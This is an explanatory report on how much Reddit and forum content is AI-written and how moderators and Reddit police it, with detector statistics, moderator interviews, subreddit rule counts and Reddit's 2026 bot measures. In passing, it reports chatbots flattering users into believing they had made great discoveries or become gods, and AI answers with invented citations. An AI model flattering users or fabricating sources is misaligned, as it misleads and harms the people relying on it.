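Sun and colleagues flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments from July 2024, the last month of their Reddit data, as AI-written. Their sample contained 982,440 comments dating back to January 2022, all at least 150 characters long, so it includes many comments that the other study dropped. But when they tested the detector on 53,321 Reddit texts written by people, it wrongly flagged 1.70%.

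The flagged comments are a mixture of AI text that the detector caught and human text that it got wrong. If *s* is the true share of AI text, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then:

flagged share = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Solving for *s* gives:

*s* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The paper doesn't state the detection rate for Reddit, but it can be estimated from other results. The detector correctly classified 98.3% of human texts and 98.4% of all texts, so if the test had equal numbers of human and AI texts, it caught about 98.5% of the AI ones. The true share of AI text is then (2.45 − 1.70) / (98.5 − 1.70), or about 0.8%.

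However, a false positive rate of 1.70% is probably too high for these comments. The detector flagged only about 1.3% of them from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so the formula would give a negative share of AI text for those months. The flagged share at the start of 2022, 1.31%, is a better choice for *f*. Using it raises the estimate to (2.45 − 1.31) / (98.5 − 1.31), or 1.2%.

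The detection rate is also uncertain, because the researchers tested the detector on AI text made with their own prompts. AI text is harder to detect when someone tells the chatbot to write casually or edits its output. The table shows the result if the detector caught only half of the AI comments on Reddit.

| False positive rate | AI share if the detector caught 98.5% | AI share if it caught 50% |
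|---|---|---|
| 1.70%, from the test | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1.31%, from before ChatGPT | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The flagged share remained small after early 2023, never going above 2.95%. With the better baseline and the high detection rate, that peak corresponds to an AI-written share of 1.7%.

The detector found far more AI text on other sites. On Medium, the flagged share rose from about 1.8% before ChatGPT to 37% in October 2024. On the question-and-answer site Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to around 20% by autumn 2024. A general failure to detect AI text therefore can't fully explain the low figure for Reddit, although short, informal comments may be harder to classify than articles. Sun and colleagues suggest that Reddit's moderators and downvotes keep AI text out, and that chatbots are bad at the jargon and in-jokes of individual subreddits.

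When AI text is this rare, a flag is poor evidence that a particular comment was written by AI. The detector would flag 2,450 out of 100,000 comments from July 2024. If AI wrote 1.2% of the 100,000, about 1,155 of the flagged comments would be by AI and about 1,295 by humans. More than half of the flags would therefore be wrong, even though the detector labels over 98% of comments correctly.

Some people are also more likely than others to be falsely accused of using AI. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an OpenAI detector built to recognise GPT-2, a model from 2019, flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is only 0.4 percentage points, but it made the first group's posts about a quarter more likely to be flagged. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, according to the paper,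 and newer detectors may have a larger or smaller bias.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI text doesn't seem to have flooded Reddit by late 2025. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used Fast-DetectGPT to score 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, to check whether AI-written posts were hiding a fall in the number of people asking questions. They compared average scores for text from January 2021 to November 2022 with those for text from January 2024 to November 2025, instead of labelling individual texts.

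The main result is that the share of AI-written posts rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points more on subreddits that give practical information, such as r/legaladvice, than on hobby subreddits such as r/knitting. This doesn't show how much AI text either kind of subreddit has. The difference would be 2 points if AI posts had risen from zero to 3% on the first kind and 1% on the second, or from zero to 13% and 11%.

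The average detector scores give a rough idea of how much of the newer text AI wrote. If AI had written many of the newer posts, the scores should have risen, but they fell slightly in every group of subreddits. On the information subreddits, the average fell by 0.1 points. For AI to have written 20% of the newer posts there, human posts would need to have become less machine-like by 0.5 to 0.75 points on the detector's scale. Such a large change in how people write is hard to believe, but a smaller one could easily offset the effect of a few per cent of AI posts on the average.

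The evidence on comments is weaker because the detector often missed AI-written ones. Ibrahim and Zaki had four language models write posts and replies, then measured how often the detector scored a random AI text higher than a random human one. Guessing would give 50%. For posts, the figure was between 88% and 97%. For comments, it was 79% with GPT-4o and between 55% and 66% with the other three models. Binoculars, a detector that uses two language models instead of one, did better but was still unreliable on text from two of the four models.

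This is also a reason to think La Cava and colleagues missed some AI comments, since they used Fast-DetectGPT too. The comments they studied were longer and therefore easier to judge, but their threshold was very strict. Detection is likely to get harder, since GLM-5.2, the only one of the four models released in 2026, was the hardest to detect in the test on posts.

AI text is much more common on the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million webpages and estimated that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimated 10% for English-language pages in July, but it counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and didn't correct for AI text that its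 detector missed.

Old pages bring both figures down. Bestvater and colleagues flagged more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, which is the fairer figure to compare with Reddit because the Reddit studies counted comments by the month they were written. But Pew Research Center could date only 10% to 15% of pages, and those may not be typical of the rest.

The web figures don't necessarily apply to Reddit. About four fifths of the growth in AI text came from sites that few others link to, including those of small businesses, which may use AI to fill a page cheaply. The share was 12% among the most heavily linked sites. Still, the web's overall share has more than doubled since the beginning of 2025. If Reddit's share has grown at the same rate from its much lower level in mid-2024, AI now writes about 3% of its comments. This is an extrapolation, and Reddit's share may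 have changed at a different rate.

### Forums about AI and the future

Forums about AI could have more or less AI-written text than the average forum. Their members know the tools well, and on Medium the share of articles flagged as AI-written was highest for technology and software development. But many users of r/Futurology distrust AI, and someone who thinks language models are a scam is unlikely to use one to write their comments.

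Complaints on such forums can't replace a measurement of how much text is written by AI. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common subject, complained about posts with "zero human thought behind them" and suspected that bots were creating accounts on their own. Another user replied that they saw no such problem in their own feed. Both may be right, since people who read the newest posts see more from new accounts than people who read the most popular ones.

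Researchers could measure the share of AI-written text on r/Futurology with the method that works for Reddit as a whole. They would first run a detector on the forum's comments from before November 2022 to find out how often it wrongly flags members' writing. It may wrongly flag long, formal comments about technology more often than casual ones about films, so an error rate from other subreddits might not apply. They would then run the detector on recent comments and correct the result using the forum's own error rate. They should use comments instead of posts because most posts on r/Futurology are links to news stories.

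Two forums where people often discuss AI already have much of the data needed to estimate how much forum text is written by AI. The EA Forum (2026) now runs an AI-text detector on new posts and labels them according to the result. LessWrong, a related forum, automatically rejects posts that score too high, so its published posts contain less AI text than people submit. If both forums released monthly counts of their detector results, including rejected posts, outsiders could see how much AI text people try to post on forums like these.

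## How forums police AI-written posts and what suspicion does to debate

Moderators who ban AI-written posts find most of them by reading closely, and they seldom learn whether they were right. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) is based on interviews with 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. Together they ran more than 100 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive. The researchers looked for communities that restrict AI, so the interviews help explain why some moderators oppose AI text but don't measure how common that opposition is.

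### What moderators look for

Nine of the moderators complained about the quality of AI-written posts. One said that AI answers hedge more than a person would and often don't address the question. Four worried about false information. A moderator of r/AskHistorians called AI text "truthy-seeming" because it came with invented citations, which make an answer look well researched. Readers fooled that way may stop trusting the forum's genuine answers too.

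Ten moderators objected even to accurate AI text, because they think people come to their forums to interact with other people. On r/changemyview, users post an opinion and invite others to change it. A moderator there said that when ChatGPT has written the opinion, the poster hasn't stated a view that anyone could change.

Eight described malicious uses. On r/news, a group used automated comments to build its accounts' karma, Reddit's reputation score, and then used those accounts to try to sway discussion. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters disguised advertisements for a coin as an ordinary user's research.

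Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for telltale wording to spot AI text. Six checked the account's history, for instance for a sudden change in writing style. Four noticed when a post didn't sound like the forum's regulars, and four looked for factual errors. On r/museum, for example, a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of would arouse suspicion. Six also pasted posts into detection tools, although most moderators knew these were unreliable. According to a moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short fiction, one tool flagged every poem.

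Some of these cues also fit an honest newcomer, who has a young account and doesn't yet write like the regulars. Others have probably become less useful since 2023, because newer models make fewer factual errors and repeat themselves less.

A moderator of r/news said "there has to be a lot that we're missing", but most of the 15 moderators were confident in their methods, which Lloyd and colleagues found concerning. Each obvious case that moderators catch seems to confirm that their methods work, and they don't notice the AI posts that pass as human. Seven said that AI posts had become rarer since their forums made rules about them. They may be right, since well-meaning users tend to comply, but posters may also have become better at hiding their use of AI.

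### Which forums have rules about AI

The number of English-language subreddits with a rule about AI more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024, from 1,348 to 2,808. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, compared the published rules of 227,737 subreddits and found that the share with an AI rule rose from 0.6% to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The researchers used a language model to identify the rules, and its labels closely matched those of a human reader on a test sample.

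The overall share is low partly because more than two thirds of subreddits publish no rules. The next table covers only the 99,969 subreddits with published rules in a larger collection from November 2024. Its percentages are calculated from the mix of topics that the researchers found among forums with and without AI rules.

| Subreddit topic | Share with an AI rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Art | 20 |
| Celebrity | 17 |
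| Entertainment | 5 |
| All topics | 4 |
| Humor | 1 |
| Support | 1 |
| Politics | 1 |

Art and celebrity forums top the list because most of the rules are about pictures. About 57% of the AI rules mention images or art, and only 7% mention text, though many others ban "AI content" in general. On celebrity forums, 77% of the rules cover fakes, mostly heavily edited photographs. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that people had become more hostile to AI-written arguments.

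The most common reasons in the rules were low quality (13%), inauthenticity (12%) and low effort (11%). Only 3% mentioned ethics, and fewer than 1% mentioned inaccuracy. The percentages for all 11 reasons in the analysis add up to 57%, so at least 43% of the rules gave none of them.

A forum without an AI rule doesn't necessarily welcome AI text. The researchers suspect that moderators write such rules after a dispute, so a forum whose members already agree may never need one. Moderators can also apply other rules, and some of the moderators interviewed treated AI text as plagiarism. r/Futurology had no specific rule about AI text in early 2025, but its moderators could have removed such posts on other grounds.

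### From total bans to labels

Of the AI rules, 55% were total bans, 24% were bans with exceptions, and 18% required people to disclose their use of AI. About 1% required the use of AI, on forums for showing what it can make. One forum's rule allowed AI-written salsa recipes if the poster made the salsa and photographed it.

r/WritingPrompts has one of the strictest policies and bans anyone who uses AI. Some users argued that ChatGPT is just another writing tool, like a spellchecker. The moderator's answer was that the forum exists for writers to practise, and someone who only types an instruction into ChatGPT gets no practice.

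r/CryptoCurrency tried disclosure first. In late 2022 and early 2023, people could use AI for part of a post if they said so. Many didn't say so, quality fell, and the community decided on a ban. Disclosure rules have a basic weakness, because people who want to deceive readers won't label their posts. The Effective Altruism Forum avoids this by labelling posts according to a detector's result, but the labels are then only as accurate as the detector.

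Translation is a harder case. An r/AskHistorians moderator saw nothing wrong with an expert writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it, since the ideas are still the expert's own. The rules that r/opensource announced in October 2026 exclude AI-translated posts, according to Popular AI. Such a ban disadvantages people who know a subject well but write poor English. But moderators can't easily tell a translated answer from a generated one, so anyone could claim to have used AI only for translation.

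LessWrong requires a human to vouch for the text of a post, which makes that person responsible for its claims even if an AI wrote them. Moderators can ask the poster to explain or defend a claim, which is easier than proving who wrote a sentence. A person who vouched for the text without reading it carefully will probably struggle to answer.

In 2025, r/accelerate banned more than 100 users for believing that they had made great discoveries with chatbots or become gods. The moderators objected to what chatbots had done to these users, not to who wrote the posts. One moderator wrote that AI was "rizzing them up" (charming them) in an unhealthy way, and 404 Media reports that the moderators had seen more such users that month. Rules about AI text would not have helped, since the users may have written every word themselves.

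### The r/changemyview experiment

In 2025 it emerged that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview without disclosing it, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Two years earlier, Lloyd and colleagues had interviewed two of the forum's moderators and recorded their concern about AI as low. One of them expected AI to make trolling easier but thought trolls were not hard to recognise there. The experiment posed a different problem because its comments were meant to contribute to the debate.

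Researchers have a scientific reason to study persuasion on a real forum such as r/changemyview, where people can ignore a comment, argue with it or leave, unlike in a survey experiment. Telling people that a machine wrote a comment would also change the result, since they might discount it for that reason alone.

Members of r/changemyview who didn't know about the experiment could not agree to take part, and they were outraged when they found out. Reddit condemned the "improper and highly unethical experiment" and filed a complaint with the university, according to Administrata. A forum like r/changemyview depends on members taking strangers' arguments seriously enough to reconsider their own, but the experiment gave them reason to wonder whether any persuasive stranger was a person.

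### Reddit's measures in 2026

Reddit's own measures mainly target fake accounts and spam, not people who post AI-written text. On 25 March its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts with signs of automation might have to prove a human was behind them. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first checks would use Face ID and passkeys, and that Huffman expected the checks to be rare.

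A passkey requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor, which suggests a human is present but doesn't prove that two accounts belong to different people, according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit was therefore also considering World ID, a service that scans people's faces to show that each is a distinct person. Reddit planned to use government identity documents only where the law requires them. Registered bots that follow the rules would get an "App" label. Reddit says it has long been removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day.

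None of this stops a verified human from pasting in a chatbot's answer. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)" and left the matter to individual communities.

In July, Reddit said it was using language models to find spam, including coordinated activity that looks genuine. The target was largely disguised marketing. Chatbots draw heavily on Reddit for their answers, so companies plant such marketing there, hoping ChatGPT or Gemini will mention their brands (Deccan Chronicle, *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI*, 2026).

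Reddit said its systems caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, blocked 23 million views of spam and cancelled nearly two million fake votes. Reddit can only estimate the blocked views, which average about 920 per item if the first two figures cover the same material. The cancelled votes may matter more for debate, since a single early vote can change how prominent a comment becomes.

Reddit also reported that users saw 20% less spam. Engadget gives this as the change between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while Social Media Today describes it as a change over a year, which would average only about 5% a quarter. Reddit can count only the spam it recognises, so the true fall could be smaller if spammers have become harder to detect.

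The third measure, in August, was the Rules Hub, an optional tool that uses language models to enforce a subreddit's own rules. It judges whether a post breaks the intent of a rule, according to *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026). Reddit's older tool, Automoderator, mostly looks for particular words or patterns. Moderators write the rules and choose whether the Rules Hub removes suspect posts or sends them for review. They can try a rule on old posts first and read logs of the tool's decisions.

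Moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the Rules Hub by August. Reddit had made it available to new subreddits and planned a wider release later in 2026, but said it was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

A keyword filter for "AGI" would catch careful essays along with repetitive threads asking when AGI will arrive. A language-model tool like this might tell them apart, so moderators could restrict the repetitive threads without blocking the subject. But it could also enforce a rule against "hype" so broadly that it removed most hopeful posts. Moderators could see this in the logs, but ordinary users would still not see the removed posts.

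### When people suspect a writer

An accusation of using AI takes seconds to make and is hard to disprove. A moderator of a political subreddit told Lloyd and colleagues that the mere possibility of AI text leads users to accuse one another, which the moderator considered uncivil. On r/Zelda, a forum about the video game series, arguments about AI art filled many comment sections. Some users attacked people for using AI, and others accused those critics of gatekeeping.

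Lloyd and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI than others, and AI detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. They also cite studies that found people trust someone less when they believe that person is using AI. A wrongly accused writer may therefore lose readers' trust even if moderators never act.

Some moderators take care to avoid mistakes. One on r/explainlikeimfive said the team might watch an account for a while before deciding, because it didn't want to ban someone who hadn't used GPT. On r/changemyview, moderators don't rely on detection tools alone and try to talk to the user first.

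Checking only the posts that readers have reported can make a detector much more useful. When AI writes about 1% of comments, more than half of a good detector's flags can be wrong. If AI wrote 20% of reported posts, a detector that catches 98.5% of AI text and wrongly flags 1.31% of human text would be right in about 95% of its flags (0.2 × 0.985 / (0.2 × 0.985 + 0.8 × 0.0131) ≈ 0.95).

The calculation assumes that readers and detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful. Both may mistake formal, predictable English for AI writing. The detector's result would then seem to confirm the readers' accusation, even though both were based on the same style. Asking the writer about the argument is a better check because it doesn't depend on style in the same way.

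Readers also dismiss arguments because they suspect AI wrote them. Whether this is fair depends on how much the argument relies on the writer's own experience. If a comment claims that AI progress will slow down because improvements are becoming harder to find, readers can judge the reasoning without knowing who wrote it. But a comment from someone who says they lost their job as a translator to AI is evidence only if that person exists.

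Moderators have a good reason to be strict about AI-written posts even when the arguments are sound. An r/AskHistorians moderator complained that people can post AI text very quickly, while moderators have to read all of it to assess it. Readers have the same problem, so skipping a long comment that looks machine-written can be a sensible use of time, although it doesn't refute the comment. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video game forum, said that low-effort posts also discourage people who want to write their own.

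Strict rules are also simpler, because moderators who allow some help from AI have to decide how much is too much. The r/changemyview moderator who accepted posts "juiced up by ChatGPT" still wanted them to be sufficiently the poster's own words, and two moderators could easily disagree about what is sufficient. A total ban avoids that disagreement, but it doesn't make AI text easier to recognise, and it rules out uses that even some strict moderators consider legitimate, such as helping people who write poor English.

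The case for strict rules against AI-written posts is strongest on forums where people come to write and read each other's writing, such as r/WritingPrompts. On a forum for debating the future, a ban protects readers' time but may exclude good arguments. Requiring posters to answer questions about their posts would keep more of those arguments, but it would also give moderators more work.

### Suspicion in AGI threads

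Much of this evidence comes from forums about history, fiction, art or games, so it bears only indirectly on AGI threads. The moderator interviews and the count of AI rules describe whole communities, and neither compares AGI threads with other threads. The complaint about AI-written posts on the Effective Altruism Forum was not specific to posts on AGI. r/accelerate is closer in subject, but its moderators banned people for what they believed.

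People who write hopefully about AGI may still attract more suspicion, because heavy users of AI tend to have a better opinion of it and readers may guess that an enthusiast let a chatbot write the post. Even if enthusiasts are slightly more likely to do this, that is a poor reason to accuse anyone. If AI wrote 2% of hopeful comments and 1% of gloomy ones, a reader who suspected every hopeful comment would be wrong 98% of the time.

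Accusations could also become a way to silence people. Reddit plans to use comments that call out suspected bots as one of the signals in its detection system. According to PPC Land, some users fear malicious reports against people with minority views, who might then have to prove they are human. AI enthusiasts would be obvious targets on a forum that leans against AI, as sceptics could be on r/accelerate.

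Researchers could measure this bias with comments about AGI from before November 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. Volunteers would read hopeful and gloomy comments of similar length and style and guess whether a human or an AI wrote each one. If they blamed AI more often for the hopeful comments, their suspicion would depend partly on the opinion expressed. The researchers could then show comments to a new group, tell half of them that other readers had accused the author of using AI, and ask everyone how convincing the argument was. Unlike the members of r/changemyview, these volunteers would have agreed to take part, and the researchers could tell them afterwards which accusations were invented.
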